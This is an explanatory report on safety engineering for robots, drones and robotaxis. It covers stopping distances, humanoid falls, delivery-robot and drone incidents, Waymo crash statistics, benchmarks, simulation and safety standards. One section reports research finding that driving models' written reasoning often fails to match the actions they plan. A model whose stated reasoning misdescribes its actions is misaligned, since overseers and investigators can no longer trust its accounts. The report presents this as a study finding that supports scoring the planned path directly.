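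A robot that works without a fence around it needs a protective stop, an automatic halt when a safety sensor detects a person too close. On many wheeled robots, the sensor is a laser scanner that sweeps a beam horizontally just above the floor. The robot slows down when a person enters the scanner's outer zone and stops if they enter the inner zone.

Engineers can also vary the zone with the robot's speed, which is called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must always be able to stop before a person walking straight towards it could reach it. The international standards for industrial robots give the minimum distance, which in simplified form is

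S = v(T + t) + uT + B + C + Z

where v is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, and u is the robot's speed. T is the time the system takes to respond, t is the braking time and B is the braking distance. C allows for how far a person can reach past the sensor's field before the sensor detects them, and Z covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

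The table gives the result for a robot that responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. These figures are invented, but realistic for a mobile robot.

| Part of the distance, in metres | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| Robot moves before braking | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Robot brakes | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Person's reach | 0.85 | 0.85 |
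| Measurement errors | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 2.10 | 3.44 |

Doubling the speed adds 1.34 metres to the required distance, nearly half of it because the person has more time to walk while the robot brakes. Even a very slow robot needs about a metre, to allow for the person's reach and for measurement errors. In a busy aisle 3 metres wide, a robot that keeps these distances would spend much of its day stopped.

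Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the formula assumes a limit on how people behave instead of predicting what they will do. Here the limit is a speed of 1.6 metres per second. The guarantee fails for someone running at 3 metres per second, who would need 2.8 metres of clearance from the slower robot. The assumption is reasonable in a warehouse, where a manager can forbid running, but not on a sidewalk, where children run.

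The formula also assumes that the sensor detects the person. For older safety equipment, engineers can calculate how often the circuits will fail. Digit's safety computer meets a grade called performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. But the newest Digit relies on AI to detect people, and an AI model can miss a crouching worker even when every circuit works. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* calls for measured error rates for such models and for monitoring after deployment. Digits had logged about 65,000 hours by September 2026, nearly all behind barriers, so they have little experience of working near people without them.

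### Why a two-legged robot can't just switch off

Cutting the power makes most factory machines safe, or at least safer. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections, so it falls without power.

The average humanoid robot is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to Prather and Keller's *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025). If its centre of mass drops 75 centimetres in a fall, it releases about 490 joules, some 15 times its kinetic energy when walking at 1 metre per second. Most humanoids have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

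Agility added an external safety controller to an early version of its humanoid robot Digit, but this introduced a new hazard: the robot fell over when it had communication problems. Agility then put a safety computer inside the robot and gave it a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the system keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, then cuts the power.

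A robot needs working motors, balance sensors and a charged battery to make a controlled stop. If a knee motor has failed, software can't stop the robot gently. People nearby therefore need to be far enough away to avoid being hit if it falls, as well as to avoid a collision. Adding the robot's height of 1.63 metres to the 2.10 metres in the table gives about 3.7 metres. A circle with that radius covers 43 square metres, more than twice the area of one of the plexiglass enclosures Diez wants to remove. However, the space can be used for other purposes whenever the robot moves on.

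Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, can respond to a nearby person by sitting down. This is a good response because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall, but sitting takes time, so the robot has to detect the person early. Wheels would avoid most of the problem, and Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable around people than similar robots on wheels. Legs seem to add little on a flat warehouse floor and make more sense where there are stairs.

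### The missing standard for humanoids

No published international safety standard covers robots like Digit in the workplace. MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, summarises the reasons given in a proposal for one. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines. The standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

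Work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. That timeline would put publication in mid-2028. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, listed the standard as a committee draft in June 2026, and it appears not to have been published since. It will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid serving customers in a shop. For those settings ISO points to its service-robot standard, which had a revised version in final draft in June 2026.

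China is trying to move faster. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported a draft plan in August to write at least 100 standards by 2028. On 2 December the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one each on mechanical and electrical safety, according to Xinhua. The ministry is asking for comments on whether to start these projects, so the requirements have not yet been set. The government also wants the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand by the end of 2026, so companies will put many of these robots to work before there is agreement on how they should stop.

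### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

Sidewalk delivery robots are wheeled boxes about the size of a picnic cooler or a small fridge. They travel at around walking pace and weigh far less than a car, so a collision is much less likely to kill someone. They operate without fences or floor markers, and the people around them don't wear vests. Companies rely on cameras, maps and remote staff instead.

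In September 2025 Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, when a robot run by Serve Robotics moved into his path and stopped. Someone on foot could have stepped around the robot, but a scooter can't move sideways. Stopping would have been the right response on a warehouse floor, but here it blocked his way.

Robots that stop on kerb ramps are a recurring problem for wheelchair users because the ramps are narrow. A robot 60 centimetres wide on a ramp 1.2 metres wide leaves a gap of 60 centimetres, and many powered wheelchairs are wider than that. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy road when a Starship robot blocked the ramp she needed, leaving her stuck in the street as the lights changed. Starship paused its service there and later resumed it. To stop safely, such a robot must keep the ramp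 clear as well as avoid contact.

On 15 January 2026, a Brightline passenger train destroyed a delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks in Miami. No one was hurt. The robot's operator, Coco Robotics, blamed a rare hardware failure and said its robots had crossed there routinely for more than a year. A witness said this one had been stuck for about 15 minutes. If so, Coco had time to act even though its staff could not move the robot. US rail crossings have a blue sign with an emergency number that people can call to get trains stopped. An operator whose routes cross railways should have those numbers ready and call as soon as a robot stops on the rails.

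Remote staff can misread a scene too. In 2022 a Serve robot rolled through a police cordon outside a high school in Hollywood after a bystander lifted the tape. On a screen, this can look the same as an officer giving permission, and the person supervising the robot apparently took it that way, even though Serve's rules told staff to route robots around such places.

Cities have responded differently to delivery robots. San Francisco capped their number in 2017 and required a person to stay near each one during tests. Toronto banned them from sidewalks in 2021 after disabled residents objected. Chicago allowed a trial, and in late 2025 a resident, Josh Robertson, started a petition to pause it that drew thousands of signatures. Some cities have little choice because state law can override their rules. Pennsylvania's 2020 law classes delivery robots as pedestrians, which is a poor fit because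 a robot blocking a ramp, unlike a pedestrian, can't hear someone ask it to move.

### Delivery drones that cut their own power

Amazon's delivery drones fly over sidewalks, but they still have to land. On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones fell at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, because their software wrongly registered that they were on the ground while they were still returning to a landing pad. The first cut power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 metres), and the second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet.

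Bloomberg's account, in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), used documents from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. It said a software update had made rain more likely to confuse the drones' lidar height sensors, and that the drones had been flying in light rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The official probable cause, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is a wrong altitude reading caused by a recent software update, with no mention of weather. The update is well established as the cause, but the role of rain is doubtful.

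Amazon's previous model had two metal prongs underneath that pressed in when it touched the ground. Its software registered a landing only if two of three sensors, the lidar and the two prongs, indicated one. In the air, the two unpressed prongs would have overridden a false lidar reading. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. It called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to do the same job, and it later changed the software to use several sensor inputs. The company is right that nobody can be certain the old design would have prevented the crashes, but prongs that cannot press in at 200 feet provide very strong evidence that a drone is still flying.

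The drones had the same underlying problem as a humanoid robot. Switching off the motors is correct when the machine is on the ground but disastrous otherwise, so that command should require stronger evidence than most others.

### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two more MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. This account comes from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop at about 6:58 a.m. and found nothing in the way. The crane was already on site but still folded, and its crew raised it between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49. Amazon's next scan was due around midday, so the crane could have stood raised for four hours before Amazon checked again.

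The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03. The second drone left Amazon's delivery centre at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes later, and flew the same way. It hit the crane while the operator was still examining the damage from the first strike, and a battery fire followed. NTSB Reports shows the second drone losing height in the last four seconds of its data, which ended about 160 feet beyond the crane.

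A twice-daily scan is a kind of map, and this one went out of date within an hour, which was probably hard to avoid. The second strike was much easier to prevent, since a rule against launching along a route where a drone has just vanished would have kept the second drone on the ground. Waymo may have missed a similar chance to prevent repeat errors when several of its cars entered closed freeway lanes on one day.

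Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona on the Thursday and said they would resume the next day, according to Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. The company said its review had found no fault in the drones, and it added inspections for obstructions such as cranes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told regulators that two crashes into one obstacle suggested a "systemic problem". The pilots seem closer to the truth, because even if both drones worked as designed, the design relied on the airspace being clear, and nobody was checking that it was.

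In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable after a delivery in Waco, Texas, and made a controlled landing. Within three months another hit an apartment building near Dallas, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*.

### Who pays for predictability

How predictable a place is depends above all on whether one organisation controls it. The Hercules robot's software may be simpler and more reliable than a robotaxi's, but the robot could not operate on a sidewalk. Surprises still happen in controlled places, as they did at Erith, but they are rarer, and the owner can prepare for them with sprinklers and staff who know where the exits are.

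Amazon pays for its own floor markers and fences, though its employees have to do faster, more repetitive work. On a public street, other people may have to pay for or adapt to changes that benefit a company. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that self-driving cars would work sooner if people around them behaved more predictably, and that the public should be asked to be "lawful" and "considerate". US motoring groups made similar demands in the 1920s, when they campaigned to keep pedestrians to crossings and made "jaywalking" a term of ridicule, as the historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Streets became more predictable for drivers, but pedestrians lost the freedom to cross where they liked.

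Smooth sidewalks, clear kerb ramps and accurate lists of road closures would help people as much as machines, and they are worth public money whether or not a robot ever uses them. But a rule that made wheelchair users wait for robots would take space from people who already have little of it and give it to a delivery company.

The Tolleson crane is a harder case. US rules generally require builders to notify the Federal Aviation Administration of structures more than 200 feet tall, and of shorter ones near an airport. The crane reached about 197 feet, and Amazon's drones flew at about 200. Regulators could make builders report shorter cranes, which would also help helicopter pilots but would add paperwork for thousands of firms that gain nothing from drone deliveries. Amazon could instead fly its drones higher, since they can operate at up to 400 feet, or fit them with sensors that reliably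 detect cranes. Amazon should pay for that change, because the crane was there legally and drone delivery is the newer use of the airspace.

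## What tests, simulation and road miles show about rare events

Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver. Those miles are the most direct evidence of how the software behaves, because the traffic was real and nobody chose the events. They are good evidence about common crashes, but data on rare events builds up slowly, so companies also rely on recorded scenes, simulation and software that detects unfamiliar inputs.

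### How many miles without a death

If a fleet has fatal crashes at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual practice is to rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, or r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

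NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US death rate at 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025. A fleet would need to drive about 252 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than the 2024 average, and about 273 million for the 2025 average. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million.

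Even a fleet with half the 2024 death rate would probably fail this test, because its chance of driving 252 million miles without a death would be e^(−1.5), or 22%. After one death, it would need about 400 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, but the rule of three does not apply to its record of fatal crashes because the rule requires that none have occurred, and its cars have been in some. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several cars waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The national fatality rate is also a poor comparison for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

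### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's latest figures cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They include every crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit and anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas. Waymo left out freeways, gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and added an estimate of unreported injury crashes.

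If Waymo's cars had crashed as often as human drivers, they would have had about 1,024 injury crashes. They had about 183, or 82% fewer. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, or 95% fewer.

The table gives the main types of injury crash. Its 95% intervals come from a standard calculation for random events. They are slightly too narrow because the calculation treats the figures for human drivers as exact.

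| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–100%) |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
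| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

By the same method, the interval is 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the serious ones. The second interval is wider because it is based on only three crashes.

Waymo assumes that human drivers do not report 32% of their injury crashes. This is a national figure that may not fit these cities and could bias the comparison. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the expected number falls to about 700 and the reduction to 74%, so the adjustment explains only a small part of the difference.

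The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, has checked the comparison by another method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 977 separate incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. All three researchers read the accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or company name. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

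The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The study also includes a fair comparison of rear-end collisions, which the earlier research lacked. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. The interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, which is evidence against Waymo's braking causing many extra crashes but does not prove that the cars are better than average at avoiding them.

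Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage and its accounts of the crashes. No other operator publishes enough mileage for the same comparison. Of the 64 Waymos in the crashes, 31 were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with someone in the Waymo. If the rate had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Waymo would still have most of its advantage in injury crashes.

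The average human driver is also a lower standard than a careful one. Even so, two different methods found a large reduction in crashes, and chance or reporting differences are very unlikely to explain all of it. Waymo's cars almost certainly crash much less often than the average human driver on the city streets where they have driven.

### Why a good average can hide a repeated mistake

Waymo argues that its low crash rates show its cars can handle many of the difficult situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. This reasoning is sound for situations that come up regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but not for rare ones, because they contribute so little to the average crash rate.

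If a software fault injured someone every time a car met an event that occurs once in 20 million miles, it would cause about 14 injury crashes in 271 million miles. Adding those to Waymo's 183 would reduce its advantage over human drivers only from 82% to 81%. A fleet of 20,000 cars that drove as much per car as Waymo's did in early 2026 would cover about 27 million miles a week, so the fault would cause more than one injury crash a week. Because the cars share their software, one successful repair could also stop the fault in all of them.

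Many of the failures in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix do not affect the crash rate, because passing a loading school bus without hitting anyone, or delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes, does not count as a crash. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it excludes the times cars entered closed lanes there. As with closed lanes, a better measure would divide the number of failures by the number of times the cars met the situation. Two failures in 50 encounters would be alarming, however many ordinary miles the cars drove in between.

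### Why old miles count for less after an update

Past miles are evidence about the software version that drove them. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a school-bus fault that miles driven on earlier versions could not have revealed.

If a software update changed everything, the count of miles would restart from zero. A fleet that drives four million miles a week covers 16 million miles in four weeks. If there were no deaths in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, about 16 times the 2024 human rate. The fleet would need more than a year on unchanged software to reach 252 million miles.

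Most updates change only part of the system, so discarding all the old miles would be too strict, but it is hard to know which miles still apply to the updated system. The school-bus fault came from a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions, which affects driving on almost every street.

Waymo combines all its software releases in one comparison, which can hide a sudden change. If an update doubled the injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, adding 16 million new miles to 250 million old ones would raise the average only to 0.71. Looked at separately, the new miles would contain about 21 crashes instead of the 11 expected at the old rate, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. Waymo is right that splitting the data would make each result less certain and that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown, but it should also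 publish figures for common crashes by software release. This would not help with rare events, which may not occur even once in a full year.

### Collections of rare scenes

Recorded scenes let researchers test new software on the same rare event as often as they like. In 2025 Runsheng Xu and colleagues at Waymo released a set of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, of events that they say make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. The events include construction zones, debris on the road and unusual vehicles. People rated several possible paths for each clip from 0 to 10, and a model scores well if its plan stays close to a highly rated path. The set provides images from the current moment but no video, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026).

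Wagner and colleagues built their own dataset, KITScenes LongTail, from two years of driving in south-west Germany. It has 1,000 nine-second scenes with video from six cameras, and they reserved 400 for testing. The scenes include road closures, accidents, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each scene comes with an instruction, such as overtaking a truck on the right, and the model must plan the next five seconds.

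A plan that matches the expert driver's path scores up to 10 points. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction scores up to 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0. A plan that matches none of the reference paths gets 3.5, and any plan loses up to 2 points for jerky or winding driving. This scoring is fairer than measuring the distance from a single correct path, because a driver can often deal with an obstacle in several ways.

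Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, assembled a larger set of 20,000 clips from Motional's cars in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of recorded clips from 1 to 10. People then reviewed those that scored at least 5 and confirmed about 82% of them. The unusual feature had to change how the car drove, so a strange object beside the road was not enough. The planning score is

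score = C × D × (0.3P + 0.2S + 0.5H)

where C measures how well the plan avoids collisions that would be the car's fault and D whether it stays on the drivable area. P is progress along the route, S is smoothness and H is similarity to what the human driver did. Multiplying by C and D means that smooth driving can't make up for a crash.

Tests like these can reveal a weakness cheaply, but they can't show how often a car will crash, because nobody knows how many miles of ordinary driving each scene represents. Small samples also leave the failure rate uncertain. If a set had 20 scenes of one kind and a model handled them all, its failure rate on such scenes could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. The way scenes are selected can also leave out some dangers. Gemini rated the Motional clips using only the front camera, so people may never have reviewed a clip in which the danger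 came from the side.

The recorded traffic also does not react to the plan. Wagner and colleagues compared their score with results from a simulator in which traffic does react, and found a correlation of 0.59, so their score accounts for only about a third of the variation in those results.

### Whether reasoning can replace experience

Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. For example, a model might write that the right side of its lane is closed, so it will slow down and steer left. Yu and colleagues argue that language models can help with rare scenes because they learned broad common-sense knowledge in training. If so, a car could work out what to do in a new scene, much like Olson's 16-year-old just after driving lessons.

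The best of these models outperform earlier ones. UniAD, an influential 2023 model that does not reason in words, scored 3.29 out of 10 on KITScenes LongTail. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06, and its average distance from the expert's path was 2.5 metres, compared with 10.9 for UniAD. None of the models had trained on the dataset. But Alpamayo 2's median score was 3.5, the default score for a plan that matches no reference path. Another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, lower than UniAD.

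Alpamayo's lead is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because Alpamayo was also trained on more driving. UniAD's developers trained it on a public dataset with 5.6 hours of driving, by Huang and colleagues' count, while the public dataset that accompanies Alpamayo has 1,700 hours. When Wagner and colleagues blocked Alpamayo 2's written reasoning from reaching the part that plans the path, the model's score rose slightly, from 5.06 to 5.10.

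Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training models of the same design on the same clips and correct paths. Some also learned from written explanations of where things were, why the driver acted as they did and what would have gone wrong otherwise. With all three kinds of explanation, the planning score rose from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100, although the model wrote nothing while driving.

Having the model write out its reasoning while driving did not help. The version that did this scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for the equivalent version that did not, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. A car at 25 mph travels 19 metres in 1.7 seconds.

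Training on similar clips still mattered. An older Alpamayo model that had not trained on the Motional clips scored 50.45 on them, while a UniAD model that had scored 55.65. Most of that gap came from Alpamayo driving less like Motional's drivers, since it was slightly better at avoiding collisions. When Huang and colleagues limited work zones to 20% of the training clips, their best model's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. The drop may be partly due to the smaller number of clips overall, but it fits the earlier finding that examples of work zones help a great deal.

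Reasoning therefore seems to help a model learn more from each example, but there is little evidence yet that it can replace the examples. The case for replacing them may become stronger as models improve. For now, a company that cites its model's common sense as a reason to collect fewer rare cases is claiming more than the results support.

### When a model does not do what it writes

Written reasoning could also help investigators if it matched what the car did. Wagner and colleagues compared the steering and speed changes that ten models described with those in the paths the models planned. Depending on the model, at least one action differed in 50% to 97% of scenes. The path planned by Alpamayo 2, the best planner, completely matched its description in only 14% of scenes.

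The test is strict because a model must match all four actions in a scene. A model that matched each action 80% of the time, independently of the others, would match all four in only 41% of scenes. But Alpamayo 2 matched only 56% of individual actions, so the test's strictness does not fully explain its poor result.

Eight of the ten models wrote better actions than they planned, and their scores rose when Wagner and colleagues had a simple program carry out the written actions. The other two, the Alpamayo models, planned better paths than they described. The researchers then made these two models' reasoning increasingly random until it became nonsense, and the models still planned largely sensible paths.

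Such a model may therefore output "I will slow down" without slowing the car, or plan a sensible path but give a poor explanation for it, so safety tests need to score the path itself.

### Generated worlds

Developers can use simulation to test events that are too dangerous to stage and too rare to wait for. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive scenes (Waymo, 2026). In one demonstration, Waymo's software avoids a vehicle driving the wrong way. The scene begins as a recording of a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar images.

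This kind of simulator works in a loop. It starts with a recorded or invented scene, and the driving software chooses an action. The world model generates what the sensors would probably detect after that action, and the software chooses again. An engineer can therefore run the same wrong-way encounter thousands of times with different speeds, weather and traffic.

Older simulators depend heavily on what a company's own cars have recorded. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the company's new model can simulate situations "never directly observed by our fleet". Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant. The model can do this because it draws on Genie 3, which Google trained on a large and varied set of videos, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

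To turn simulated crashes into a real crash rate, an engineer has to know how often the event happens:

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × chance of a crash in each encounter

Simulation can estimate how often the software crashes in a rare event, but not how often the event occurs. If a car met a wrong-way driver once in 10 million miles, and the software crashed in 2% of 100,000 simulated encounters, the estimate would be one such crash in 500 million miles. With that many runs, chance variation in the 2% would be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

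That precision is misleading if the simulated driver is unrealistic. A real wrong-way driver may be drunk and hold the same course, while the simulated one swerves away at the last moment. If the true chance of a crash were 6%, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of three, and another million runs would not correct it. In the earlier tests, Vista and GEM usually generated safe outcomes from the half-second before a real crash, which shows that this kind of bias can be large.

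Simulated images can be unrealistic too. Wagner and colleagues note a large difference between real camera images and those from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Newer methods produce better-looking images but can introduce visual errors. Waymo can check generated rain against recordings of real rain, but a generated elephant is much harder to check because ordinary videos contain no lidar data and few lidar-equipped cars have encountered an elephant.

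A simulator that uses a model trained on videos is less limited by what its makers imagined, because it can generate details that no engineer specified. But people still decide which scenes to request and how much of the world to include. At a dark traffic light, a simulated robotaxi might stop, ask for help, get an answer and cross correctly every time. In San Francisco, the problem was that other cars were queuing for help from the same staff, which a simulator that tested one car at a time would not have shown.

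A crash in simulation is a useful warning, and engineers can investigate it and often reproduce it on a test track. A million simulated miles without a crash are much weaker evidence, because the result depends on which events the simulator included and how realistic they were.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

Since no test can cover everything, a car also needs to detect when it encounters something new. The simplest method, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel studied in 2016, is to flag an input when the software gives a low probability to its best answer. Other methods measure how far the input lies from the training examples, or run several models and flag the cases where their answers differ.

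In 2021 Robin Chan and colleagues tested such methods on street pictures containing objects, such as animals, that the software had no category for. They set each method to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels and measured the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flagged. The low-probability method wrongly flagged about 72%, and the best method about 15%. In 2022 Matej Grcić and colleagues reduced this share to about 10%.

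A detector that misses only 5% of unfamiliar things may therefore raise far too many false alarms to be useful. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but it then misses more unfamiliar things. Suppose a detector gives every scene a strangeness score. Ordinary scenes average 0 and unfamiliar ones 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.36 catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes but also flags 8.7% of ordinary ones. A threshold of 3.09 flags only 0.1% of ordinary scenes but misses 54% of unfamiliar ones.

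If 3,000 cars each assessed a new scene every ten seconds, remote agents would receive almost 1,600 false alarms a minute at the lower threshold and 18 at the higher one. If each alarm took an agent one minute to answer, Waymo's 70 or so agents could handle only the 18. Waymo would therefore have to use the higher threshold, at which the detector misses more than half of what it is meant to find.

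The measured miss rate applies only to the test objects, which researchers had to think of and photograph. Many of the failures on real roads involved only familiar objects, such as cones, ramp signs, a pickup and a tow truck. A detector that looks for odd shapes would probably have flagged none of them.

Software can also detect unexpected events by comparing its forecasts with what happens. Suppose it forecasts that a towed pickup like the one in Phoenix will drift sideways by almost 3 metres in the next second, but the pickup stays in the lane. A mismatch that large is strong evidence that the software's model of the object is wrong, even if it has classified the object as a pickup with complete confidence. This method doesn't need a list of unusual cases, but it works only after the forecast has begun to fail, so the car must still have enough time and space to slow down.

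## What standards and laws require when a machine is unsure

Suppose a storm at night has brought a power cable down across a residential street, and a robotaxi is approaching at 25 mph. Its sensors all work, but no map or closure feed lists the hazard. If its lidar beams are a tenth of a degree apart, the gap between them is about 5 centimetres at a distance of 30 metres, so a scan can miss a cable 2 centimetres thick. The cable may look like a line of tar in the camera image. In a real case in March 2023, two Cruise cars in San Francisco drove through warning tape and got tangled in fallen overhead wires.

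Engineering standards describe how a maker should prepare for such a hazard. Laws determine how much of that work a regulator checks before the car carries passengers.

### Harm without a broken part

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, is little help with the cable because nothing in the car has broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that a system causes while working as designed. Engineers using it look for a weakness in the design, such as poor detection of thin objects, and for the conditions that trigger it, such as a dark, wet road. The standard divides the situations a car may meet into four areas.

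| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The cable lies under a street lamp, and tests show that the car stops | The cable lies on a dark, wet road, and tests show that the car often misses it |
| Unknown | The cable lies along the kerb. No one has tested this, but the car would pass it safely | The cable hangs at windscreen height. No one has thought of this, and the car would drive into it |

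The maker shrinks the known hazardous area by changing the design or the service. It could train the software on pictures of cables, or keep cars off streets with power cuts, and then repeat the tests. The unknown hazardous area is harder to shrink because engineers can't fix a situation they haven't found. They search for such situations by analysing the design, varying scenes in simulation and driving on real roads. Each one they find moves into the known area. The standard requires the maker to set a target for the remaining risk and produce evidence of meeting it, but not to eliminate the unknown area entirely.

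Engineers can estimate how often a fleet will meet a kind of event it has not met before. One method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is to count the kinds of event that have appeared exactly once. If a fleet has logged 2,000 surprises, and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, then about 300/2,000, or 15%, of the next surprises will be of a new kind. If the cars react dangerously to 2% of new kinds, about 0.3% of surprises will be both new and dangerous. At one surprise every 10,000 miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet slightly more than one of these a week.

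The accuracy of this estimate depends on the log. A car that drives over a cable without detecting it records nothing unusual, so the log is most likely to omit the events that engineers need to find.

### Limits a car can check

A maker can also exclude a hazard from the operational design domain. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, divides the description of a domain into scenery (such as road types), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). The most useful limits are ones the car can check for itself. It can compare its position with a map, and estimate visibility from how far away its lidar still detects objects. "No fallen cables" is a poor limit because a car that can't detect a fallen cable can't tell that it has left its domain.

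The car also has to act before it reaches a limit. If fog steadily cuts visibility from 200 metres to a limit of 100 over one minute, and the car needs 45 seconds to find a safe place to stop, it must start looking by the time visibility falls to 175 metres. Advance warning gives it more time. CEDR, an association of European road authorities, describes cases in which a car receives information about bad weather or road works further along its route. A power company's list of faults could warn the car about the cable in the same way.

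### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers what the safety case for a driverless vehicle should contain. Koopman led work on the original draft.

In its safety case, a company might claim that its car detects 95% of fallen cables in time and that staff keep cars away from 80% of the streets where cables are down. If the two kinds of failure are independent, only 1% of fallen cables would remain a danger (5% of 20%). But a severe storm makes cables harder to detect and power companies slower to report them, so an assessor should ask for evidence from storms.

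UL 4600 lists topics the safety case must address, requires independent assessment and has the maker track safety indicators after release. It does not include a driving test with a pass mark. One indicator could be how often a car touches a cable. If that happens more often than the safety case assumed, the safety case is wrong even if nobody was hurt, and the maker has to fix the problem.

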